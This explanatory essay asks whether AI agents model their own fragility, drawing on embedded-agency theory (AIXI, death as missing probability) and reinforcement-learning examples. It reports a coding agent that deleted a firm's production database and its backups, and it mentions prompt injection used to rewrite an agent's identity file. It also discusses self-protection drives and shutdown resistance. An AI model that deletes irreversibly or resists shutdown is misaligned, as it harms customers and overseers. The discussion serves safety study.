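# Whether AI systems can model their own fragility and that of their environment, and how to test it

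## What it means for a system to model its own fragility

A system models its own fragility if it holds information about what can make it fail, alter it or end it. It may also hold information about which things around it its actions can damage. Both topics come up in the theory of rational agents, in robotics and in the study of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies now let these models operate computers with little supervision, so a model with a wrong estimate of its own reliability, or of the durability of what it works on, can destroy something that nobody can restore.

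Suppose a small company asks a language-model agent to repair its booking software on a live server, while customers are using it. The agent reads log files, edits code, runs commands and looks at the results. The logs are long, and it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Its session may crash at any point. The bookings are stored in a single database that has no backup.

Something close to this happened in April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the account of Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Crane said a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the firm's production database and its backups in nine seconds, with one call to a cloud provider. Some rental companies then had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment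 after acting autonomously*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and the most recent data the firm could restore was months old.

### How a language-model agent runs

A language model consists mainly of weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as learned numbers that set the strength of the connections between the model's processing nodes. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed during ordinary use. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, changes them again. While the model processes an input, it computes activations, temporary numbers that carry intermediate results from one layer to the next. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*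 gives the limit as one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the others. *SIA* (2026) defines the system prompt as fixed text that precedes every call to the model and frames the task.

On its own, the model only produces output. A scaffold is ordinary code that turns this output into commands, runs them and feeds the results back to the model. Together, the model and scaffold form an agent, a system that chooses actions over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes in its definition that an agent does this with little to no human oversight.

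This arrangement limits where information about the system can come from. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a short course for users, divides the information available to a model into what training left in the weights and what the current context holds. The same division applies to facts about the model itself. The weights were trained before the repair job began, so they hold nothing about this server or this session unless somebody fine-tuned the model on the company's records. They may hold a good deal about language models in general, and perhaps something about how this one tends to fail. Facts about the server and the session have to come from the context, and the activations have to combine them with the model's other information.

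### Self-models, embeddedness and the two fragilities

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) collects standard definitions of "model", some narrower than others. In machine learning, a model is a mathematical construct that generates predictions from input. More generally, a model is a representation of some system, entity or process. A self-model fits the general definition. It is information inside a system that represents the system and that the system can use to predict or decide. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) similarly describes earlier work on robots as learning a representation of oneself that helps with prediction, planning or adaptation. A language model can therefore model text well whether or not it contains a self-model.

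An agent is embedded if it is a physical part of the environment it acts on, which means the environment can change or end it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent with a person playing a video game, who sees the game through a screen, acts on it through a controller and cannot be harmed by it. An embedded agent has no such clearly separated inputs and outputs. It is also smaller than its environment, is made of the same sort of parts, and can reason about and change itself. All of these properties cause problems for formal models of rational choice. On the server, the agent's notes and the database may share a disk, so a command that fills the disk can stop both.

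A system's fragility is how easily it fails, changes or ends, and under which conditions. This definition is incomplete until we specify what "the system" is. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) lists five things that a language model's "I" might refer to: the weights, the running instance, the family of related models, the goal and the preferences. Each ends under different circumstances. A server crash ends the running instance, but the weights survive on other machines and another instance can take up the same goal. Deleting every copy of the weights destroys them, but successors in the family may continue. A claim that an agent "represents its own end" therefore has to specify what ends, or it is unfalsifiable.

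Fragility of the environment is how easily things around the system suffer damage that is difficult or impossible to undo. It depends largely on facts that are not in the command itself. The same deletion means an hour of work if a recent copy exists on another machine, and the loss of the bookings if none does. PocketOS did have backups, but knowing only that would not have helped an agent judge the danger.

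### What can break

The system's most obvious failure is a wrong answer, as when the agent misreads an error message and repairs a component that was working. The context window is a harder limit. Anthropic's API rejects a request if the input alone exceeds the window, and if a newer model reaches the limit while generating, it stops there, even if the repair is not at a safe stopping point. Accuracy and recall degrade before then, as text accumulates.

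Lost memory is harder to notice. To keep a long job going, the software around a model can have the model summarise the conversation so far and replace the original with the summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic's course for users warns that compaction may drop details, and *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists the removal of critical facts as a possible effect of compressing an agent's context. Suppose the company mentioned the missing backup in its third message, and the job is now three hundred messages long. If the summary leaves that fact out, the agent continues with a false picture of the database, and nothing in its context window shows that anything is missing. A crash removes everything the agent had not written to a file.

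Other people can also change what the agent is. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes OpenClaw, a framework that keeps an agent's identity, memory and disposition in editable text files, which the agent loads each time it starts. An attacker can plant instructions in material the agent reads (prompt injection) and get an agent with write access to edit the file that describes its own character. If the supplier replaces or fine-tunes the model, the agent's notes about which repairs it handles well will describe the earlier model. The operator can also shut the process down.

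In the server case, the environment includes the deleted database, which nobody can fully rebuild, and the broken booking service, which a restart may fix but would also cause an outage. It also includes the company's customers and their own customers, such as the traveller at the counter who has no car reserved.

The agent's fragility and its environment's fragility interact. If the session crashes halfway through converting the database to a new format, the agent's failure damages the data. The risk depends on how likely the session is to crash and whether anyone can restore a half-converted table. An agent that knows only one of these would misjudge when to stop and make a copy.

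### Stating, forecasting and acting

People say loosely that a system "knows its limits" when they mean one of three different things: it can state true facts about itself, it can predict its own failures, or it acts differently because of those predictions.

When asked about itself, the agent on the server may correctly answer that it is a language model, that its context window is finite and that it sometimes makes mistakes. It could have learned all of this from training text about language models in general. The same agent may then estimate a 95 percent chance of finishing a repair whose logs will not fit in its context window, without taking into account the limits it just described.

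Another agent might correctly estimate a 40 percent chance of failure and then run the conversion on the only copy of the data. Nothing in how a language model works guarantees that its estimate will govern the command it writes next. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) makes a related argument about answers to hypothetical questions. A questionnaire tells the model that its weights will be retired tomorrow and asks whether it will copy itself. A working agent would find the same fact in one line of an email, between lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and would have to notice that it mattered. The two situations also differ in the available actions, the interaction with the surroundings and the model's internal processing. The paper presents its case as preliminary and the question as empirically open, but its argument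 is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts an agent's behavior from its answers.

An agent can also act carefully without forecasting anything. Its scaffold may block every deletion until a backup exists, or fine-tuning may have trained it to copy files first. Such an agent protects the database equally well on tasks it would never fail and tasks it would nearly always fail. A good record on the server is therefore weak evidence of a self-model until someone has excluded fixed rules like these.

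According to Techzine, the PocketOS agent indicated after its error that it had made assumptions without verifying them and had lacked insight into the impact of its action. This was true, but the agent didn't need to forecast anything to say it, because the error was already on record. The statement also came too late to change the outcome.

A system may answer a question about itself correctly without using that information, and it may also carry information about itself that it cannot state. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' activations when identical text appeared in a conversation as the model's own message, the user's message or the system prompt. In 13 of 25 models with public weights, the activations distinguished the model's own message from the other two. Only seven of those 13 could identify their own messages when asked.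 So a wrong answer about itself does not show that a system lacks the information.

### Gauges and self-models

Even simple devices can carry information about a system. A battery gauge tracks the charge of the phone that contains it, and a thermostat acts on its reading by switching the heating on. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, count a phone's internal flag for moisture in the charging port as a trivial self-model, and rank slightly above it a learned model of the phone's charging behaviour that adapts as the battery ages. But these devices lack generality. The thermostat measures one quantity and has one response, and if its sensor drifts, it cannot represent the possibility that the sensor is wrong.

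Lewis uses a thermometer to distinguish telemetry, such as transmitting a reading of 45°C, from a system modeling its own fragility. He imagines a thermometer that compares the reading with the fact that it is midnight in winter, concludes that something unusual must be heating the room, checks with the smoke detector and puts a fireproof layer over its own casing. This thermometer treats the reading as evidence about its own situation and combines it with other facts to make a decision that no designer linked to that number in advance.

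Language models can have gauges too. Anthropic's interface gives only two of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a running count of the space left in the context window after each tool call, for instance that 165,000 of 200,000 tokens remain. By itself, this count is like a battery gauge. If each log file on the server takes up 60,000 tokens, there is room for two more but not a third, and an agent that works this out will save its notes before opening the third file. The gauge doesn't guarantee that the agent will do this calculation or act on the result.

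### Three conditions

A claim that a system models its own fragility can be broken into three conditions, each of which can fail separately.

The first is accuracy against ground truth, which is the independently measured fact used to check the system's statement or forecast about itself. Forecasts of success have two measures. Overconfidence is the amount by which the predicted success rate exceeds the actual rate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports a Gemini agent that, looking back over its finished attempts, predicted success in 77 percent of cases when the true rate was 22 percent, an overconfidence of 55 percentage points. Discriminatory power, or AUROC, is the chance that the system gives a higher estimate to a task it will solve than to one it will fail, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Both measures are necessary because an agent that answered "22 percent"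 to every task in that experiment would show no overconfidence, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its forecasts would be useless for choosing which repairs to attempt.

The system's model of its fragility must also be specific to that system. "Language models make mistakes" is accurate, but it applies to all of them. If the company halves the agent's context window or swaps in a weaker model, a forecast specific to that agent should change, while a list of general facts will stay the same. A useful baseline is an outside predictor, either another model or a simple classifier, that predicts the system's behavior from public evidence. A system can meet the specificity requirement with information anyone can read, such as a token counter. It does not need privileged access, meaning information about its own states that an outsider could not obtain as reliably with the same resources.

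The remaining condition is that the information causally affects decisions, so changing it while holding the task fixed should change the choice. Li and colleagues tested this for authorship rather than fragility. They found the few directions in the activations that mark a message as the model's own and replaced the values along them with those for a user's message. In every configuration they edited, the model almost entirely stopped claiming the message as its own. Edits along random directions had much smaller effects, and the model's arithmetic stayed intact. In several configurations the edits also changed which role the model took in a guessing game that never asked who wrote what, which is much better evidence that the model uses the information than a correct answer would be.

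A forecast can change what an agent does and still be wrong. Suppose a successful repair saves the company ten hours of work and a failed one adds ten. Attempting the repair is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one half. An agent that acts on an estimate of 77 percent will attempt it, which is a mistake if the true chance is 22 percent. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) reports that all the models tested made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, but that those estimates were too optimistic. Better forecasts would improve such a model's decisions but would not affect an agent that ignores its forecasts, even though the two might look identical in a log of failed repairs.

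These conditions don't settle whether a system is conscious. They concern what information a system has and how the system uses it. A phone that rations its battery meets a narrow version of all three, and nobody concludes that the phone feels anything. Li and colleagues set subjective experience aside because no accepted test can establish it from the outside. Someone who thinks machine experience is impossible and someone who thinks it is likely could run the same trial on the server and agree on every result.

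## What formal theory says about agents that can be destroyed

The standard mathematics of rational choice leaves out the machine that does the choosing. The clearest case is AIXI, an idealised learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Its definition is complete enough to show exactly why AIXI cannot represent damage to its own computer.

### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI takes turns with an environment. On each turn it sends an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward (a number). It aims to collect as much reward as possible over all its turns, without knowing in advance how the environment works. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that take a list of actions and return a list of percepts. It drops every program whose output conflicts with the percepts received so far, and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where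 ℓ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. To choose an action, AIXI considers every possible future up to the last turn. It averages over the percepts that the programs predict, and assumes that it will pick the best available action on each of its future turns.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as a formal definition rather than an algorithm, because AIXI is only limit-computable. This means a program could print guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody could tell when they had settled.

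Suppose that AIXI ran on a computer anyway, and that an anvil hung over the computer on a rope. AIXI could learn a lot about these objects, and some of its programs would correctly predict that cutting the rope crushes the computer. But no program in the class represents the computer as the thing that chooses AIXI's actions. The planning rule assumes that AIXI will keep choosing the best action on every turn to the end, whatever happens to the computer. AIXI can therefore consider the hypothesis that its actions will stop having any effect, but not the hypothesis that something will change how it chooses and make it choose the wrong actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the planning rule's assumption as a fixed policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that nothing in the environment overwrites.

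A second obstacle is that AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI itself is not, so none of the worlds it considers could contain it. Researchers call the whole difficulty the anvil problem. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the agent as "embedded" in an unknown environment and lists survival as one aspect of intelligence. But "embedded" there means only that the agent exchanges actions and percepts with its surroundings, as a person playing a video game does with the game.

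### Models that have to fit inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as a contrasting example of what they call a dualistic agent. They divide the problem of replacing such agents into four subproblems, which they regard as different views of the same difficulty.

The first problem is in decision theory, where more self-knowledge can make an agent choose worse. A dualistic agent has a function from actions to outcomes and picks the action with the best outcome. An embedded agent has no such function, only a world in which it will take one action. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it won't take some action, that action has probability zero, and the usual formula for what would follow from it divides zero by zero. A repair agent that was certain it would never delete the database could not use this formula to work out what would happen if it did. Demski and Garrabrant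 also describe a simple program that must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill and first searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. Given enough time, it always takes the five, because it proves that taking the ten would get it nothing. In formal logic this is true, because the program does not take the ten and a false premise implies anything.

Robust delegation concerns agents that edit themselves or build successors. Such an agent has to make sure that a system more capable than itself will still pursue the original goal. Subsystem alignment concerns dangers that arise inside an agent. An agent that searches widely for solutions may set off processes that pursue goals of their own.

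The subproblem that matters most for fragility is embedded world-models, the problem of how an agent can model a larger world that contains it. Counting states shows the difficulty. A memory of N bits can be in 2^N states. A world that contains this memory and one more bit has 2^(N+1) states, so whatever the agent's design, at least two different states of the world must correspond to the same state of memory.

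Bayesian learning normally starts from a list of possible worlds that includes the true one, and observations lower the probability of the others. An embedded agent can't store even one fully detailed candidate, so the true world is missing from its list, and several of the usual guarantees that it will learn the truth no longer hold. The agent also has to revise its beliefs without any new observation. For example, a repair agent could have its own source code and still not know whether that code will crash on a certain file until it has worked through the steps. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. Other open problems are how to combine models at different levels of detail, such as bytes on a disk and bookings for Saturday, and what an agent should do after discovering that its goal refers to things that don't exist as it imagined them.

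Any self-model an embedded agent has is therefore approximate, and it matters which possible failures it includes. For example, an agent can track its free disk space to the megabyte but have no record that its backups are on the same disk.

Demski and Garrabrant list another difficulty under world-models: an agent has to reason as an observer inside the world, and its evidence depends on whether and where it exists. This difficulty has a precise mathematical treatment in the case of death.

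### Death as missing probability

AIXI's mathematics already contained something like the anvil. Some of the programs in its class eventually stop producing output, and AIXI has to keep them because no algorithm can identify them all in advance. A program whose output has ended may still match everything AIXI has seen, but it adds nothing to any prediction of what comes next. As a result, the probabilities AIXI gives to all possible next percepts can add up to less than one, forming an incomplete distribution called a semimeasure.

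Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step:

L = 1 − (the sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

Suppose an agent restarts the booking service and only two percepts can follow. If "service running" has probability 0.60 and "service down" has 0.37, the loss L is 0.03. This loss is called death because the agent's policy takes as its input a history that ends in a percept. If no percept arrives, the policy has no input and the agent never acts again. The definition is general, since for any sequence of death risks there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses. But it covers only the end of the agent, so a computer that the anvil has dented, and that now chooses badly, still counts as alive.

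One could also define death as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, in which it receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. Martin and colleagues turn the first definition into the second by assigning the missing probability to a new "death percept" that has a reward of zero and repeats forever once it occurs. The probabilities now add up to one, and every policy has the same value as before because the change only adds rewards of zero after death.

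An agent with missing probability behaves as though the reward for being dead were zero, although nobody specified that value. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without any explicit representation of it. Someone who looks inside a system for a concept of its own end could therefore find nothing, even though the information is there and affects every choice.

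### Why the sign of the rewards matters

Because of the hidden zero, whether the agent avoids death can depend on whether its rewards are positive or negative. Martin and colleagues prove this for AIμ, a version of the agent that knows the true environment from the start and so has nothing to learn. If rewards are never negative, AIμ will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it will take such a fatal action whenever one is available.

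Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.5 on each of its ten remaining steps. Staying alive is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so it stays alive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −5 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the probabilities add up to one, such a shift doesn't change which policy is best, because it applies to every outcome equally. Here it can change the best policy because it applies to every outcome except death. The designer can remove the effect by adding an explicit death state whose reward shifts with the others.

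Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect for safety. An agent designed to seek termination would destroy itself once it was competent enough, possibly before it became dangerous. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk.

An agent that avoids certain death may also still accept a risk of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 each turn. The risky one gives a reward of 2, but has a one-half chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. The agent weights rewards by 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, and so on. Always playing safe then has a value of 1 and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3, so the agent plays safe. But if the chance of death falls from one half to one tenth, the value of always taking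 the risk rises to about 1.64, and the same agent, with the same aversion to death, takes the risk every turn.

Wyeth and Hutter use the example to argue against the death interpretation. A program that stops making predictions may just be an incomplete hypothesis, and the missing probability then measures the agent's ignorance. They know of no strong argument that this probability tends to match the chance of death. On their alternative reading, the incomplete distribution is consistent with many complete ones, and the agent values a policy by the worst of them. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst case is zero reward on every turn after the predictions stop, and the two readings agree. In their example the lowest reward is 1, so the worst case is a reward of 1 on each of those turns. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 and beats the safe one, which means the same probabilities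 lead to different choices under the two readings.

This objection weakens the claim that AIXI had a model of its own death from the beginning. It has less effect on the result about rewards, which also holds if the designer writes death into the agent's environment as a state worth zero.

### What survival teaches

AIXI, unlike AIμ, has to estimate its risk of death from experience. Suppose it gives even odds to two hypotheses, one in which it runs no risk and one in which it has a 10 percent chance of dying at each step. Its predicted risk at the first step is half of 10 percent, or 5 percent.

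Each step the agent survives is evidence for the safe hypothesis, because survival has probability 1 under that hypothesis and 0.9 under the risky one. The odds in favour of the risky hypothesis are therefore multiplied by 0.9 at each step. After 20 steps, even odds have fallen to 0.9^20 to 1, or about 0.12 to 1.

| Steps survived | Probability of the risky hypothesis | Predicted risk at the next step |
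|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The calculation is the same whichever hypothesis is true. If the risk is 10 percent, an agent that has survived 20 steps underestimates it by a factor of about nine.

The agent has reasoned correctly from what it knows. If 1,000 such agents start in safe worlds and 1,000 in risky ones, then after 20 steps all of the first group and about 122 of the second are still running. An agent that knows only that it is one of these 1,122 survivors should put its chance of being in a risky world at 122 in 1,122, which is the 11 percent in the table. About 12 of the 1,122 will be destroyed at the next step, which is the 1.1 percent. The forecasts are right on average over all the survivors, but they are badly wrong for the 122 in risky worlds, and nothing in those agents' histories distinguishes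 them from the rest.

An agent's estimate of its risk of death could have risen only if it had died, and a dead agent can't update. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect. Their general proof compares the true, risky environment with a twin that has the risk of death removed. If the true environment gives two percepts probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36, leaving a 0.10 chance of death, the twin scales them up to 0.6 and 0.4. The twin assigns a higher probability to whichever percept arrives, so the odds favouring the true environment over its twin never rise, and they fall at every step where the agent risks death and survives. For AIXI in a computable environment, the predicted risk of death tends to zero along the agent's own history, whatever the true risk. With a constant 10 percent risk per step, hardly any agent gets near this limit, since the chance of surviving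 50 steps is about half a percent, so the early rows of the table are the ones that matter in practice.

The result applies only to the sequence of actions the agent actually takes. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can take a safe action or one that amounts to jumping off a cliff, and that never jumps. The true environment and the deathless twin make identical predictions along its history of safe actions, so surviving gives it no evidence about the cliff, and it can still assign a high probability to death if it jumps. An agent loses its estimate of the danger only if it takes risks and survives.

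### The objection from other systems' records

Language models seem to avoid this problem because their training text includes many accounts of crashed servers, failed repairs and deleted databases, written by people who were still around afterwards. The PocketOS incident is now on record too, so later models can learn from it. The agent in Martin and colleagues' theorem has no such accounts, because its only evidence is its own uninterrupted history.

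The objection holds for fragility in general. One credible report of a similar agent dying eliminates the hypothesis that agents of that kind run no risk, because that hypothesis gave such a report a probability of zero. But the report doesn't count against the hypothesis that those agents were fragile and this one is not. Suppose that after reading the records an agent gives even odds to "agents like me, including me, run a 10 percent risk per step" and "the others did, but I don't". Both hypotheses explain the records equally well, so only the agent's own survival can separate them. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by the same factor of 0.9, and after 20 steps the predicted risk is again 1.1 percent.

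The records help an agent only to the extent that it believes it belongs to the group they describe. It may have good reasons to believe this, such as shared weights or the same scaffold, and an agent that starts out nearly certain will lose that certainty slowly. But general knowledge of how systems fail does not establish that the agent belongs to the group, which is why a self-model must meet a separate requirement of being specific to its system.

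The theorem is about an agent that never receives another percept, so it also matters whether the agent is a single session or a series of them. If a session of the repair agent crashes and the software starts a new one with the crash log in its context, the log is a new percept, and an estimate of the crash risk across the whole series can go up. Engineers can therefore use some crashes as ordinary evidence by keeping the logs where a crash can't destroy them, but this doesn't work for an event that destroys the logs too.

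### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

If AIXI's problem is that its hypotheses leave it out, the obvious remedy is to include it. Wyeth and Hutter's paper on embeddedness failures studies the most direct way to do this. Their "joint AIXI" treats its own actions like percepts, as symbols in a single sequence that one set of programs must explain. Many researchers had assumed this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no earlier detailed analysis of it.

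Wyeth and Hutter first prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn one of the simplest possible environments, in which each percept repeats the action before it. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts approaches zero. The action sequence has to be uncomputable, and an adversary chooses it. The adversary represents a real difficulty, because joint AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, and Wyeth and Hutter found few useful guarantees about what those choices would be.

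Their second, positive result is that joint AIXI eventually learns to predict every deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions, if it rescales its probabilities at each step so that they add up to one. It is still open whether this extends to environments that involve chance, though the authors think it unlikely. It is also open whether joint AIXI would ever produce the harmful sequences if it chose its own actions. People care most about that case, and the common belief that the direct approach fails remains unproven there.

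Rescaling lets joint AIXI learn these environments, but it also makes the probabilities of the next percepts add up to one, so L is zero by construction. This removes the quantity that Martin and colleagues interpret as the risk of death. To keep a measure of that risk while still learning these environments, a designer would have to include death as an explicit percept.

Other theories also place the agent inside its environment. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave AIXI and its environments access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what machines with access to it will do. The agent is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so those worlds can contain it. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, but its agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.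 Orseau and Ring went further in 2012 and treated the agent as only a part of the environment's own computation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this theory is useful, because it assumes so little.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build the most developed version. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves, and they predict their own next actions as well as their next percepts. The main problem this solves arises when agents model each other. Suppose two agents each keep a list of policies that the other might follow. If the first agent adds the second's actual policy to its list, its beliefs change, and its own best policy may change to one that is missing from the second agent's list. If the second agent then adds that policy, its own best policy may change in turn, and so on without end. Meulemans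 and colleagues stop this regress by proving that a predictor exists that covers all computable universes and also universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

Their agents can also treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, a classical agent defects because its choice doesn't affect the copy's. An agent that predicts itself as part of the universe can expect the copy to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues see a parallel in current AI agents based on foundation models, which also predict actions and percepts together. For example, the repair agent's network has learned to predict both the commands and the server's replies in a transcript.

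None of the four contributions that Meulemans and colleagues list concerns damage or death. Self-prediction lets an agent include itself in its model of the world, which AIXI doesn't do, and consider hypotheses in which its own behaviour changes. Survival still affects its evidence, because the agent learns only from histories in which it is still running.

### Self-protection or care

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers agents that take damage into account. He observes that the standard way of planning can't represent damage to the agent, because the agent computes its future choices with the machinery it has now. It can't work out what it would choose with twice the memory or with half its sensors gone. His self-modelling agent instead looks back over its history, records how much value followed each action, and learns a model that predicts value from actions.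 It then takes the action with the highest predicted value. If losing a sensor has led to poor results in the past, the model can learn this without simulating a damaged version of the agent. Hibbard compares this with chess programs, whose playing strength rises so regularly with search depth that people can predict how well an improved program will play before building it. He sees no circularity in an agent that models itself, because an agent with limited resources will learn only an approximate model.

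Such an agent needs experience of damage to learn from, which Hibbard proposes to provide in stages. At first the system only observes while safe substitute agents act in its place. Its designers then force damage, self-protective actions and improvements on it, so that it can learn how each affects the value it obtains. It chooses freely only after that. This addresses part of the survival problem, because the agent can learn from injuries. But since it cannot learn from its own destruction, it has to estimate that worst case by extrapolation or from the records of others.

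Hibbard also discusses damage to memory. Orseau and Ring had shown that if the environment can rewrite an agent's memory, the agent cannot always be certain whether it has done so. Hibbard suggests that a more realistic agent could keep a small protected memory with keys for checking the rest, which would give it a reason to guard the protected part.

Hibbard expects that agents will generally protect themselves if they include their own vulnerability in their calculations, because being damaged or switched off would make them less able to achieve their goals. He credits Stephen Omohundro with pointing out in 2008 that agents with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "basic drives". Hibbard objects to the word "drives" because an agent has no drive apart from its goal and will protect itself only when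 doing so serves that goal.

Man and Damasio, by contrast, proposed in 2019 that engineers build robots with soft, vulnerable bodies that must keep their own condition within safe limits, as living things do. They suggested that a machine with something of its own at stake might come to care about what it does. Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in 2023 that artificial agents need this kind of vulnerability to develop real empathy, and that an agent able to recognise suffering without being affected by it would behave like a sociopath.

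The result about rewards shows that an agent's model of its own fragility does not by itself determine whether the agent avoids destruction. AIμ avoids death when its rewards are positive and seeks death when they are negative, though it has the same perfect model of what will kill it in both cases.

The same holds when the agent's choices affect people. Suppose the repair agent correctly puts the chance of a disk failure at 20 percent, and a second disk has room for either its own notes or a copy of the customers' bookings. If its reward depends only on how many repairs it completes in future, it saves the notes, but if it loses reward whenever customers lose their bookings, it may save the bookings instead. The forecast is the same in both cases, and a more accurate one would not make the first agent save the bookings.

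Hibbard could accept all of this, because his prediction covers only agents whose goals are better served by staying intact. He wants designers to derive an agent's goals from human values, so that it protects itself only when people would want it to. He warns against programming self-protection directly, because such a program might treat people as threats and disable them as a precaution. His prediction remains a reasonable default, since most tasks people give machines go better if the machine keeps running. But it assumes that staying intact serves the agent's goals, which is false of the reversed agent in Martin and colleagues' proof and would be false of an agent that placed enough value on letting its operators switch it off.

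The argument that vulnerability leads to care is missing a larger step. A system that knows from its own case how heat ruins a circuit or how a full disk stops a service may well be better at recognising the same danger to others, but an attacker could use that knowledge as easily as a rescuer. For an agent to care about others, their condition has to affect what it finds rewarding, and vulnerability alone doesn't bring this about. Experiments with simple learning agents can add or remove that connection without changing the agent's own vulnerability. This is harder with language models, because nobody can directly observe how they value outcomes. If a model resists shutdown in an experiment, the cause may be an accurate picture of what shutdown does or a goal that shutdown would frustrate, and the resistance alone doesn't show which a designer would need to change.

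## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

In simulations and robotics laboratories, experimenters create the fragility themselves, for example by setting how often an agent slips or by removing part of a robot's leg. They therefore know the ground truth and can compare the system's choices with those an accurate self-model would support. Unlike AIXI, simulated agents can also learn from fatal mistakes, because the experimenter returns them to the start and lets them continue learning.

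### A cliff and an agent that slips

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, includes a task called cliff walking. On a grid of four rows and twelve columns, the agent starts in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent loses one point for each ordinary step. If it steps into the cliff, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start. The shortest route takes 13 steps, going up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal.

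The agent's unreliability is a setting called ε, here 0.1. On each step the agent has a 10 percent chance of moving in a random direction, and otherwise it makes the move it currently rates highest. Designers add the random moves so that the agent tries things it would otherwise never try. With four directions to choose from, any particular slip has a probability of 2.5 percent. On the shortest route 11 steps are exposed: the first, where a slip to the right goes over the edge, and the ten directly above the cliff, where a slip downwards does. Ignoring the slips that make the agent repeat a step, the chance of at least one fall is

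1 − 0.975^11 ≈ 0.24

At 100 points a fall, the route along the edge loses an average of about 24 points to falls. A detour along the top row takes 17 steps instead of 13, so it loses only four more points for the extra steps and carries almost no risk of falling. If the designer cut ε to 0.001, the chance of falling from the edge would drop to about 0.3 percent, and the shortest route would be better. The best route therefore depends on the agent's ε as well as on the map.

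Q-learning and SARSA are two standard algorithms for learning such a route. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), the total reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s. After every step they move one entry part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning: target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

SARSA: target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

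Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the cell the agent reaches, and γ is the discount on later rewards, set to 1 in this task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints the two programs one after the other, and this term is the only important difference between them.

Suppose the agent walks along the edge into a cell that is six steps from the goal. The best action there is worth −6. Stepping down is worth about −113, which is 100 for the fall and 13 for the new journey. Q-learning's target is −1 − 6 = −7, even when the agent's next move takes it over the edge. SARSA's target is −7 on most visits but −114 on the one visit in forty when the agent slips downwards, so it averages about −9.7. These penalties add up along the edge until a higher row has the better value. Q-learning records the falls only in the value of stepping down from that cell, which its target leaves out because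 it uses only the highest value.

Q-learning therefore learns the edge path, and the agent keeps falling off it. SARSA learns the longer path and collects more reward during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that SARSA learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including its random moves. If the designer gradually reduces ε to zero, both algorithms eventually learn the edge path.

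SARSA thus meets the conditions of specificity and causal effect, but only minimally. Its values depend on how often this particular agent slips, and those values determine its route. But the table has no entry for the slip rate, which only lowers the values of certain cells. On a new grid with a cliff somewhere else, the agent would have to fall again before it avoided the edge.

### An action that damages later control

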